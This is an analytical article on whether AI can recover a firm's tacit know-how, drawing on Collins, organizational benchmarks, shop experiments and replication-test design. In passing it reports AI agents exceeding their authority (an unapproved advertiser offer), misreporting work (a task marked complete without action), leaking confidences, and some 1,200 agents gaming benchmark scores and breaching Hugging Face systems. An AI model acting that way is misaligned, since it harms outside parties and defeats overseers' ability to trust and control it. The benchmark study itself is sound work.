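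His later argument bears more directly on chip makers. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) point out that scientists at the frontier settle what to believe mostly by talking within small, closed groups. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They all decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and associated the paper's style with cranks. Language models don't take part in such conversations, and the published record contains only what survives them.

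Circuit diagrams for the TEA laser, for example, didn't say where to put a heavy capacitor, so most newcomers placed it on the bench. People who had learned from a working group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor above the laser, which kept one of the leads short enough for the laser to work. By the time physicists understood why and wrote it down, newer lasers had their own unwritten tricks. Collins and Thorne conclude that there will always be some knowledge that hasn't been written down yet, however much AI models read.

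They also think that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write more answers down. Their example is a set of altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle. ChatGPT failed one in 2023, and later models solved it, but by then people had discussed it in print. This explanation fits the early-2025 models they tested better than it fits newer systems that solve problems whose answers nobody had published.

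In *LLMs and practical knowledge* (2024), the philosopher Barry Smith goes further, arguing that AI will never master practical knowledge, including how to manage a company. He says an AI needs representative data, and that complex systems, such as an organism, a stock exchange or any human conversation, never behave regularly enough to provide it. But the customer-support software learned from conversations, and its suggestions helped workers solve more problems. Because the workers could catch its mistakes, this doesn't refute Smith's view of fully autonomous AI, but it is strong evidence that software can learn something useful about new conversations from past ones.

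Critics of Collins's narrower claim disagree with him partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies's definition concerns how a system represents rules internally and doesn't mention society, so Collins could accept her conclusion.

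A stronger reply draws on Collins's own long-held view that "language contains practice", meaning that somebody who spends enough time talking with experts can come to understand their work almost as they do. If so, a language model mainly lacks access to the right conversations, which a company can provide by recording its meetings and shift handovers, much as the software company recorded its chats. Collins and Thorne accept that a model could one day learn this way, though they think it would also need the general training that comes before specializing. They consider it dangerous to feed models uncontrolled speech, because expert groups work partly by keeping most people out.

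An experimenter doesn't always need to belong to the group. The physicists needed one another's judgement to decide whether a paper was worth reading, but engineers in a fab can settle most disputes with a test on the wafer, even if the result takes months. Collins agrees that machines can excel where the rules are fixed, as in chess.

### How the three kinds of tacit knowledge have fared

The evidence favours the view that AI can learn relational tacit knowledge, which stays unspoken because of secrecy or habit. The support software learned things from recorded work that nobody had written in a manual, and automated experiments can rediscover some of what experts leave out. The remaining obstacles are getting permission to record and paying for enough trials, which are serious for an outsider trying to copy TSMC but don't depend much on how intelligent the AI is.

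The evidence on somatic tacit knowledge, which depends on the body, is more mixed. Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in Science Robotics in 2025 that robot arms learned to do tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer's motherboard almost perfectly after one to two and a half hours of practice on each, with a person correcting them during training. This is close to the work of a technician who seats a delicate part in a fab, and it supports Collins's view that such skills present no obstacle in principle. But a fab needs thousands of skills, including unusual repairs that nobody has thought to practise, and the brass part suggests that today's models can't work out an unfamiliar physical job by reasoning alone.

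Collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a society, has had the least testing. The support software learned to show empathy and calm angry customers, which Collins would probably count as social skills, but it learned them for short conversations between strangers. Running a chip maker also requires knowing which manager will really approve a purchase, or when an engineer's "probably fine" is a warning, and those things differ between companies.

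Collins tests for this kind of knowledge with the imitation game, in which members of a group question someone and try to tell whether that person is one of them. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to talk about their subject without being one of them. Researchers could give an AI a year of a chip maker's meetings and then let the engineers question it.

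## What existing organization benchmarks measure

No published benchmark seems to require an AI to rebuild an existing company. Organization benchmarks instead put AI agents in charge of a simulated company or give them a job in one. The designers decide in advance what the company sells, what records it keeps and what its managers can do, so the software already contains some of the know-how that a replicator would have to recover. How much it contains varies a lot between benchmarks.

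### Technical and organizational difficulty

Barres and colleagues divide a task's difficulty into two parts. Technical difficulty is how hard the task is for someone who already has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people or other parts of the organization. Their production engineer, for example, depends on two other departments and a manager.

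Suppose that after a merger, someone in human resources has to determine a group of employees' service dates, the dates from which the company counts their years of employment. The calculation is trivial, but she has to get the facts from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, some of the information is confidential, and because the deadline is close, it matters whom she contacts first. Conversely, an engineer with a complete specification may face a very hard problem and have no reason to talk to anyone.

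A fab has many problems that are technically hard and many that are organizationally hard. For example, it is technically hard to find out that a setting at step 50 causes defects at step 350, and then organizationally hard to persuade the team that runs step 50 to change it.

Barres and colleagues list six features of an organization that create this second kind of difficulty. They collected 522 prominent benchmarks from public indices, leading conferences and AI companies' reports. They used a language model to check whether each paper claimed any of these features as part of the benchmark's tasks, setting or grading, and required a quotation to support each finding.

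| Feature | What it covers | Benchmarks claiming it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Who holds the necessary knowledge, and whether the sources agree | 66 |
| Changing conditions | Whether circumstances shift during the work | 45 |
| Incentives | Whether people want the same things, and what they stand to gain or lose | 44 |
| Timing | Deadlines, waiting, and the order in which things must happen | 34 |
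| Authority | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | 27 |
| Interdependence | How far the task depends on other people's work | 19 |

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) claim any of the six, and about half of those claim just one. The share is rising, from one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to a third of those from 2026. But tacit knowledge appears in only two benchmarks, and knowledge that colleagues hold appears in only four. Even among 523 conference benchmarks that the researchers picked because they looked organizational or involved games, only 19 had colleagues with knowledge the agent needed.

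The survey relies on the papers' descriptions, so it may miss benchmark features that the papers don't mention. Two of the four researchers also work for Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests and released its own organizational benchmark the same month. The survey counts tests rather than measuring AI's results on them, so it can't show whether AI is bad at organizational work.

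### One job in a simulated company

The best-known early test of such work was TheAgentCompany, which a team led from Carnegie Mellon University released in December 2024. An AI agent was given 175 tasks as an employee of a small simulated software company, where it used internal websites and chatted with simulated colleagues. In one task, it had to persuade a colleague to ask for less. The best model at the time finished 24% of the tasks, and a newer one reached 30% in 2025. People often cited these figures as evidence that AI was far from able to do office jobs.

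Since then, models have become far better at the technical side of such jobs, and test designers have started to test it separately from the rest. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent easy work in a company that is difficult to work in. Each of its 100 tasks, which cover 60 occupations, is one simulated day in which the agent receives work by email, chat and calendar. A language model plays the 482 colleagues, who have their own goals and authority and can pressure the agent, withhold things or refuse. The benchmark has 566 checks of things the agent must or must not do, and the agent passes a day only if it passes every check for that day.

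In one task, the agent is a television programming director whose local show has to make way for a network broadcast. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and told the people who needed to know. But on two of its three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to it, and in one of those cases it then tried to withdraw the offer.

Astra was the best of the eleven models, passing 68% of the days on a single attempt. Over three attempts, it solved 84% of the tasks at least once and 50% every time. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, those figures would be about 97% and 32%, so its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. On about a third of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

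On average, the models passed 93% of the technical checks and 70% of the organizational ones. They did worst on discretion and fairness, at 61%. Agents often declined to reveal a secret but hedged in a way that gave it away. The absolute scores mean little because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. This filter probably also exaggerates the gap between technical and organizational scores, because the technical work was easy by design and a model that failed a task had usually failed an organizational check.

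Fifty-four professionals also did some of the workdays. Working alone, they met 40% of the checks and passed 6% of the days. On a set of 27 tasks, where many of the professionals had an AI assistant, the average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than they did on technical checks and 21 points higher on most organizational checks. There was no clear difference on discretion. The comparison favors the agents because the professionals were new to the company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. Their results are also another case of capable people doing badly in an organization they don't know.

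Most of the benchmark seems to measure much the same thing as other tests. Models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. Keeping confidences was an exception. Across 15 models, the correlation with the index was 0.30 for checks of this skill and 0.87 for all other checks. There were only 36 confidentiality checks, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded both the models they had used to select tasks and newer versions of those models. If the difference holds up, models may not automatically get better at keeping confidences as they become more capable.

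The agent starts each day with a folder containing the company's handbook and notes on current work. The designers had to show, for every check, where in the simulated company the agent could have learned what to do. The advertiser's contract, for instance, was in its files. This rule makes the scores fair to the agent, but it also excludes the kind of know-how that Collins found among laser builders. A check that depended on something none of the colleagues realized was important, like the transformer in one of those lasers, would break the rule.

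The researchers tried removing the checks and instead asking five of the tested models whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40% of the days that had failed the checks. On the two days with the unapproved offer, the models approved of the agent's handling in all 30 readings. Models like these could therefore grade an organization test only if people first wrote down the organization's standards.

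### Running a whole company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has each agent run an entire company, a fictional seller of subscription software called NovaMind that starts with $1 million and no customers. Over 500 simulated days, the agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development, negotiates with business customers and posts on social media. It acts through 34 tools, and can write its own programs to use them and to analyse the company's 19 database tables. The score is the cash left at the end, and the run stops early if the money runs out.

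The market has 26 groups of customers with different tastes, some of which the agent discovers only by paying for research. Each customer subscribes if the product is good enough for the price, but the agent has to infer what counts as good enough from sales, cancellations and complaints, while competitors and the economy keep changing. Fixed formulas determine nearly all outcomes, so an agent can't succeed through persuasion.

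Sixteen models each ran the company three times. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The other 13 ended with less than they started with, and four of them went bankrupt in all three runs. But Fable 5 also went bankrupt once, and Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

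No model beat a simple set of fixed rules, which earned $15.8 million. The rules kept prices constant, concentrated advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and bought computing capacity to match recent use. But the researchers had tried many versions of these rules and kept the best one, so the rules reflected knowledge of this particular market gained by experiment. Each model had to find its customers during a single run. The difference is much like that between a fab that inherits a tuned process and one that has to tune its own.

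A model can also score well with a company that has lost all its customers, which nobody would accept from a rebuilt TSMC. Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run, and Sol had none by day 420. Both had built up cash and then let the business collapse. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the end. A test that counts only cash doesn't distinguish a working company from one without customers, and Fridman's billion-dollar definition of AGI had the same loophole.

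The simulator represents the quality of NovaMind's product as a number. The agent raises it by paying for development or a research project, and a partly random formula determines the size of the increase. An equivalent benchmark for a chip maker would let the manager buy a higher yield. The simulator also supplies clean, complete records and a full list of possible actions, so the agent mostly has to learn about its customers. That is a real and difficult part of running a company, but a lack of such knowledge was only a small part of what kept Soviet engineers behind.

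Turing's *CEO Bench*, an unrelated benchmark with nearly the same name, documents its company in more detail. The company is a fictional firm, Cirrus Sleep, that exists only as a set of more than 1,100 files. Experts wrote its accounts, payroll and sales records to agree with one another, except where a real company's records wouldn't. The hard part is deciding which figures to trust.

### A company made of agents

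In MiniCorp, AI agents fill the jobs in an online retailer of goods such as phone chargers. Zeng and colleagues used it to study how a company of agents behaves, rather than to rank models. All the agents run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and each keeps one role throughout. Each week they read the business data, message one another and propose decisions. The chief executive agent approves or rejects the proposals, and the simulated market then responds.

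The market is more detailed than NovaMind's. A shopper types a query, sees a page of results with advertisements, and may click on a product and buy it. Products that sell well rise in later searches. Zeng and colleagues compared the market's responses with published studies of real ones. For example, a temporary 20% discount raised sales by 71%, and sales stayed above normal for ten weeks after the price went back up. They worry that agents in an unrealistic market might learn tricks that work only in the simulator. They have not yet tested whether the results hold in other versions of this market.

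A new product has no sales history, so few shoppers see it until the seller has lost some money on advertising. In one run, Zeng and colleagues told three of the agents to accept early losses for later growth. The company spent about $1,700 on advertising over 26 weeks and still made $1,913 in gross profit. In an otherwise identical run without this advice, it spent about $50 on advertising, sold less than $200 worth of goods and lost $7. This is only one pair of runs, but the difference is large, and it came from advice that an experienced retailer would not have needed.

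The researchers also tested the company twice in each of ten difficult situations, such as a supplier sending many faulty units. In 11 of the 20 runs, the agents proposed the right action and the chief executive accepted it. In four more, they did part of what was needed. Success sometimes depended on a colleague. Once, the agent in charge of supply noticed that six products listed as out of stock were in the warehouse. It couldn't change the listings, so it wrote to the agent that could.

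The agents showed some habits of real offices without being asked to. The chief executive rejected proposals more often when they involved spending money. When the supply agent pointed out that 19 sold-out products were still on sale, the agent responsible replied in detail about the data and marked the task complete without taking any action.

Zeng and colleagues specified each agent's job, the data it is responsible for and the decisions it may propose. They left the agents to work out procedures, standards of evidence and when to involve a superior, so MiniCorp tests whether a group can develop some routines of its own. But every agent sees the same data. Zeng and colleagues say that the roles differ in what they may do, "not in what they may know". So the design leaves out the scattered knowledge that worried Hayek, where each person holds a piece that nobody else has.

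Zeng and colleagues built a simulator partly because real companies' records are hard to get. When Spirit Airlines went bankrupt, Google won an auction for its internal data, including employees' emails, chat messages and calendars, with a $10 million offer. It planned to use some of the data to train AI. This is at least one example of AI companies paying for firms' know-how, as Cotra expects. But Zeng and colleagues say such archives tend to be fragmentary and can't show what would have happened if the company had decided differently.

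### Vending machines and real shops

The company Andon Labs has tested AI in both simulated and real businesses, so its work gives some idea of how well the simulations predict reality. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it or go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

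By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. The best score had been rising by roughly $820 a month. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result. Andon Labs calculated this figure from what a good strategy would earn, so we don't know how much an actual person would make over the year.

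The test contains almost no firm-level know-how, because running a vending machine requires very little. The agent has no colleagues or managers, and its instructions include the machine's location, the storage address and the daily fee. It has to find out what sells and which suppliers are honest. Chen and colleagues also point out a weakness in the suppliers, which are played by language models. In the original version, a supplier sometimes rewarded an agent for promises no real business would believe.

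In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a real, small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, the model lost money, claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase, which used newer models and tools, went better and had few loss-making weeks by the end.

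Making the agent follow procedures was among the most effective changes. When someone requested a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before replying, instead of guessing. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists give a business a kind of institutional memory. Adding a more senior AI manager helped much less. The manager ran on the same model as the agent, had the same blind spots, and approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. People supplied the shop's routines, which make up much of a firm's know-how. They also stocked the shelves and protected the agent from customers, one of whom nearly got it to sign an illegal contract for onions.

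Anthropic said that simulations "only get you so far". Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later persuaded one of these AI shopkeepers to give away its entire stock. Vending-Bench simulates dishonest suppliers, but not an office of clever people with time to manipulate the shopkeeper.

Andon Labs' later ventures have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers a café in Stockholm where an AI had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. It covers only the first two weeks, when curiosity probably brought in some of the customers. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager and human staff, opened in April 2026. When a reporter visited in September, it had no customers and was losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow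 Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear reason for the shop to exist except as marketing for Andon Labs. If that is its purpose, its losses are weaker evidence about the AI's ability.

In Andon Labs' newer *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and run them in the real world instead of a simulated market. As of 5 December, the 15 businesses on its front page had together made 12 sales and lost about $2,700. One offered same-day funeral programmes, and another seems to have been aimed at Christmas shoppers. New businesses often lose money at first, so it's too early to judge these.

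Agents in Make Me a Million-Bench have to work out what people want, which is mostly fixed in advance in the simulators. In Vending-Bench, for example, customers walk past the machine whatever the agent does. An AI might therefore fail at Make Me a Million-Bench because it lacks a good idea and still be able to copy a company whose product is known.

### Re-creating software from its behaviour

The tests closest to copying a firm's product come from software. In April 2026, Epoch AI and METR published early results from MirrorCode, in which an agent must write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The agent can run the original but can't see its source code. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The researchers guessed that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to do the same.

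ProgramBench, which another team released the next month, applies the same idea to 200 programs, from small utilities to large programs such as the database SQLite. None of the nine models initially tested fully matched the original on any program. The two results are compatible, since ProgramBench includes much larger programs and counts a single mismatch as a failure. Companies have released considerably stronger models since then.

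The agent gets no design documents and no help from the original programmers, so these tests are closer to replication than anything else in this section. But the agent has an almost perfect way to check its work, because it can try an odd input on the program and see the answer within seconds. The Soviet engineers copying the SN-51 had to wait much longer to find out whether each attempt at making it had worked.

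A re-created program, like the American software that the Soviet Union copied, is finished once it works, because there is no manufacturing yield to improve or factory to run. The agent also doesn't have to support users, fix faults they report or decide what to build next, which is the daily work of the organization behind a program.

Many of the programs in these tests are open source, so a model may have read their code during training. Designers can look for signs of copying, but they can't easily rule out that a model remembers how a well-known program works. A model that rebuilds such a program may therefore have remembered it or worked it out, and the same uncertainty applies to an AI trained on TSMC's records.

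## What a valid replication test would need

A replication test can settle an argument about general AI capability only if capable systems and less capable ones would usually get different results. Bayes' rule gives the weight of a result:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if the AI is generally capable ÷ chance of the result if it isn't).

Suppose a test requires an AI to rebuild a factory from documents alone, and a generally capable AI would pass 10% of the time while a less general one would pass 1% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the AI is generally capable by 0.10/0.01 = 10. A failure multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who started with a 50% estimate that the AI was generally capable would move to 91% after a pass, but only down to 48% after a failure, because both kinds of AI would usually fail.

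The rates change if the AI is also allowed to run trial batches or question the original firm's staff. A capable AI could use trials to find what the documents left out, while a less general one would waste most of them. Answers from the staff would help both kinds of AI.

| What the AI gets | Capable AI passes | Less general AI passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
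|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Documents and experiments | 60% | 3% | 20 | 0.41 |
| Documents, experiments and staff | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.14 |

These rates are invented, but they show how each kind of help affects a test. Someone who started at even odds and bet on whichever answer the result favoured would be right about 55% of the time with the first test and about 80% with the other two. With access to staff, a failure is strong evidence against general capability, but a pass is only weak evidence for it, since the staff may have done much of the thinking.

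About nine failures of the documents-only test would shift the odds as much as one failure of the test with experiments, provided the nine had separate causes. If the same missing page caused every failure, the repeated failures would add no evidence.

### Learning, not just skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He pointed out that a person needs general ability to learn to play chess well, but a chess program can play well without learning anything. In his view, no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range. A rebuilt factory would therefore prove little about an AI's general ability until we knew how much data and experience the AI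 had needed.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) turns this idea into a test. An AI plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who are new to the game. Leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. By November, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70% with the standard one. A factory test could count trial batches in the same way. An AI that needed 40 batches where engineers needed 200 would have learned faster, even if both reached the same yield.

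The games avoid language and outside knowledge, but a factory test can't. *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing any necessary knowledge separately and adjusting the scores, so that ignorance doesn't count as inability. Before a factory test, designers could test the AI on the relevant chemistry, the equipment manuals and the details of the original process. If it answered poorly about the manuals, they could fill that gap. Surprisingly good answers about the original process would suggest that the AI had already seen it.

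The software around a model matters too. Using ordinary coding tools, two leading models cleared 14 and 15 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. *Schema* (2026) reports that both cleared all 25 when they had software that helped them write their theory of each game as a program, check it and plan ahead. Anyone who had tried only the ordinary tools would have attributed the failures to the models. A replication test should therefore let developers choose their own software, but make them finalize it before they learn which factory the AI will rebuild. Otherwise they might build part of the answer into the software.

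### Documents, experiments and staff

The documents supplied for a replication test should ideally be a firm's whole archive, including obsolete procedures and maintenance logs, rather than a tidy manual. Whoever prepares a manual has to decide what matters, and Collins's laser builders often lacked that knowledge. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in their biology trial by giving people only a goal and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant.

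The test needs to limit access to staff, for example to 40 hours of interviews. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which novice tutors replied to students' mistakes using guidelines that a language model had drawn from expert tutors' tacit knowledge. If models can also extract tacit knowledge in factories, an AI might get more from an hour with a retired technician than a human engineer would. This needs testing, because tutoring by text is very different from running a furnace.

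A test should give engineers the documents first, then let them run experiments, and let them talk to the staff last, because they can't forget what the staff tell them. The improvement at each stage would show roughly how much the added information helped.

### A human team for comparison

Human engineers have general intelligence, so their results are the best available guide to how often a generally capable system would pass. Test designers would need to try the test on several human teams, or use a finer measure than pass or fail. If three teams all failed, the true pass rate could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate all three would fail about 5% of the time.

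*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI designs research experiments, shows how to compare AI with human experts fairly. At least two experts attempted each task with the same computing budget, time and AI model to write their code. The researchers first paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours, and told them only in outline what the problem would be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, warns that people score too low if they lack time, tools or a good reason to try, which would make the AI look better than it is.

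The engineers in a factory test should come from neighbouring industries, so that they know how to run a plant but not this one. The engineers and the AI should both direct technicians who do the physical work, as in Cotra's earpiece scenario.

Designers also need to know how often a less general system would pass. The ARC Prize Foundation ran programs that made random moves for up to a million steps, to check that luck would not get them past the opening level of a game. In a factory test, the comparison could be an ordinary optimization program that adjusts the machine settings.

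Results from people can help show whether a test measures general ability. In the biology trial, participants who had only the internet were more likely to succeed in growing cells if they did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning. If more capable engineers did no better than others at rebuilding a factory, we would have little reason to treat the task as a measure of general ability in AI.

### Money, time and the target

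Teece's findings imply that the test needs a fixed budget as well as a deadline. The budget should cover everything the AI or the engineers use, including computing, materials and consultants. A sensible deadline would be based on the human teams' progress. Barres and colleagues add that a good result can hide bad conduct, such as skipping a required approval, and they would score conduct separately.

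The designers must also decide whether to fix the target at a particular date. Second Thoughts calls some milestones "self-polluting" because progress in AI changes them. For example, the share of open requests on software projects that AI can handle will stay near zero however good AI becomes, because AI will already have dealt with the easy ones. A test that requires an AI to match TSMC's current output has a similar problem, since TSMC will be using better AI as well. A fixed specification lets researchers compare systems from different years, but to learn whether a newcomer could compete, they would need to use TSMC's current output.

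Second Thoughts also warns against flukes. A simple program called Racter became a published author in 1984, mainly because people found a book by a computer amusing. A factory test could guard against flukes by requiring the plant to hold its yield for several months. That requirement would also exclude the simulated companies that ended with plenty of cash and no customers.

### Partial scores

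In a test with a 24-month deadline, a plant that succeeds in month 25 gets the same result as one that never made a working part. In the biology trial, too few people finished the main sequence of tasks for the final count to show much about the difference AI made. Each task also had an intermediate goal, but most of these came too late to separate people who had made a good start from those who had made none. The difference became clear only when the researchers tracked 22 smaller steps.

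A factory test could record the days, batches and money that each team needs to make its first working part, and then to reach 25%, 50% and 90% of the original yield. Lower thresholds make failures more informative. If 80% of generally capable systems and 20% of less general ones would reach half the original yield, missing it divides the odds that a system is generally capable by four. The designers should choose the thresholds in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

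### Leaked answers and bought expertise

A model may have seen the answers during training. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of its puzzles, the model's reasoning used the right colour for each number, though nobody had told it which colour each number stood for. The foundation took this as strong evidence that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training.

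Leaks mainly make a pass weaker evidence. If leaked records raised the less general system's pass rate from 1% to 5% in the documents-only test, a pass would multiply the odds that the system is the more general one by 2 instead of 10. To limit this, designers could prepare several processes and announce which one they chose only on the first day. They could also change a raw material or a furnace so that the original settings no longer worked.

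An AI might also steal the answer. Barres and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board to game their scores and ended up breaching the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI under pressure to reproduce a rival's process might try to break into that rival's computers, so the test would need restricted internet access and complete logs.

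An AI with a budget could also hire the original firm's engineers, as CXMT did with Samsung engineers. Choosing and managing them takes some ability, but a mediocre system might pass the test by hiring one good plant manager. The simplest rule is to allow former employees only in the stage designed for them, and to publish the hours of outside advice the AI buys.

Developers could train a narrow system on one industry's private data, giving it skill in Chollet's sense without general ability. Requiring the same system to rebuild a second, unrelated factory without further training would expose that narrowness.

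### Whether the test adds anything

A factory test would be expensive, so it should reveal something that cheaper tests don't. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that benchmarks meant to test different abilities ranked models about as similarly as benchmarks meant to test the same ability.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared the scores of 421 AI model versions on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. These four did not form a distinct group once Zhu allowed for what all the benchmarks share, but a statistical model with several underlying abilities predicted their scores slightly better than a single general score did. Zhu concludes that researchers should check both how benchmarks group together and how well their scores can be predicted. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so two tests may agree largely because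 newer models do better at everything.

The first check needs dozens of systems, each with its own factory, and nobody will build that many. The second is more practical. Before the test, researchers could use cheap benchmarks to predict how long each system will take to reach a given yield. If the predictions kept coming true, building the factory would add expense but little information.

### Two attempts to rebuild a process

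In 2000 the US government decided to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts that most of the original staff were no longer available, so engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant. By March 2007 they had a tentative process, but the material had problems in final tests. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, they needed another year and $69 million to find a workable process. An account on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the new material is at least as good as the old.

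These engineers would have failed a five-year replication test, but lost knowledge can't explain the whole delay, because some of the time went into building the plant.

The opposite case is Afrigen, a South African company that copied Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine* reports that Pfizer and Moderna had argued the manufacturing process was too complex to transfer without their oversight. Afrigen worked from public information without Moderna's help and had a candidate in two months. Fortune (2022) reported that a scientist who worked on it told Nature that making this kind of molecule is "a fairly generic procedure". But the copies were laboratory samples, and Health Policy Watch reported that the scientists couldn't yet be sure they matched the original.

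A good test process would lie between these two, hard enough that the records leave something out but ordinary enough that a company would share them. The designers would also need samples of the original product.

### A test of modest size

Ceramic capacitors, small parts that store electric charge, would be one candidate for a replication test. Workers stack thin layers of ceramic and metal and fire them in a furnace, and a machine can then test each part electrically. A company closing a small production line could hand over its archive and a stock of finished parts, and five former employees could agree to answer questions.

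The organizers build five identical small lines at a new site. Two teams of engineers from other industries run one line each, two copies of the same AI system run one each, and an optimization program adjusts the settings on the fifth. The difference between the two AI copies' results would give some idea of how much luck matters. Everyone gets the same budget and equally trained technicians, who carry out instructions but don't give advice.

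1. **Documents.** Each team writes complete instructions. The technicians make ten batches without any corrections.
2. **Experiments.** For a year, each team may run up to 200 trial batches. Halfway through, the organizers replace one ceramic powder with a slightly different one, which no archive could have prepared the teams for.
3. **Staff.** Each team gets 40 hours with the former employees and two more months of trials.

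An independent laboratory tests samples from all five lines, mixed with original parts and without labels. The main score is the number of batches each line needs to reach 90% of the original yield.

Four results would be especially informative:

- **The AI reaches the target in the second stage, about as fast as the engineers.** Lee should then worry less about missing knowledge, at least for processes of this size. The result would support Cotra's view that a good learner can work out the missing parts.
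- **The AI and the engineers all get stuck until the former staff help them.** This would support Lee. Cotra would have to rely on her other reply, that companies will train AI on their workers' know-how before anyone needs it.
- **The engineers succeed in the second stage, but the AI is still stuck after the third.** The AI's own limits would then be the likely explanation, and missing documents would be no excuse. Cotra could still expect a later system to succeed.
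- **The optimization program does as well as everyone else.** The process was too easy to test general capability, and neither side should change its view.

With so few teams, only large differences would mean much. A capacitor line also has far fewer steps than a leading-edge fab, so an AI that succeeded there might still fail at TSMC. But an AI that needed former staff to restart such a simple line would probably need them even more in a fab. Organizers could repeat the test on processes with two, four and eight times as many steps. A large factory might be within an AI's reach if the number of trial batches needed rose in proportion to the number of steps, but if it rose much faster, even a very good learner would run out of time.

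## What this implies for forecasts of automated research and development

Nobody has run a test like the capacitor trial, so forecasts of fully automated research and development rest on other evidence. Some forecasts cover only research on AI software, while others include chips, robots, medicines and everything else that people develop in factories and laboratories. Missing know-how matters much less for software research.

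### An AI company from the inside

An AI company is itself a complex high-tech organization. If everyone at Anthropic or OpenAI vanished overnight, outsiders with textbooks would probably need a long time to train a model as strong as the last one. But in forecasts of automated AI research, the AI works inside the company that trained it and can consult its documents, experiments and staff from the start. A replication test would not give it that much access.

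AI research also leaves unusually good records. Code shows in detail what a programmer did, experiments leave logs of their settings and results, and colleagues discuss much of their work in written messages. A small training experiment may finish within hours or days, whereas a process engineer may wait months for a wafer. The AI can therefore connect a research decision with its result, much as the customer-support software learned from chats labelled as solved or unsolved.

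Much of what an AI company hides from its rivals also seems easy to write down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI has sped up the company's research. Anthropic could remove confidential material before publication, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep rival developers from using its secrets to speed up their own work. If reading a few paragraphs could help a competitor, that know-how is tacit because it is secret. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and an AI inside the company can read it.

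Experienced researchers also have a sense of which ideas deserve a month of computing time, and they can't always explain their judgment. Forecasters call this research taste. It resembles the analytical tacit knowledge that Balconi found in steel and chip firms, and it is the strongest reason to think that know-how could slow the automation of AI research too.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

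The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones. The first, Automated Coder, arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

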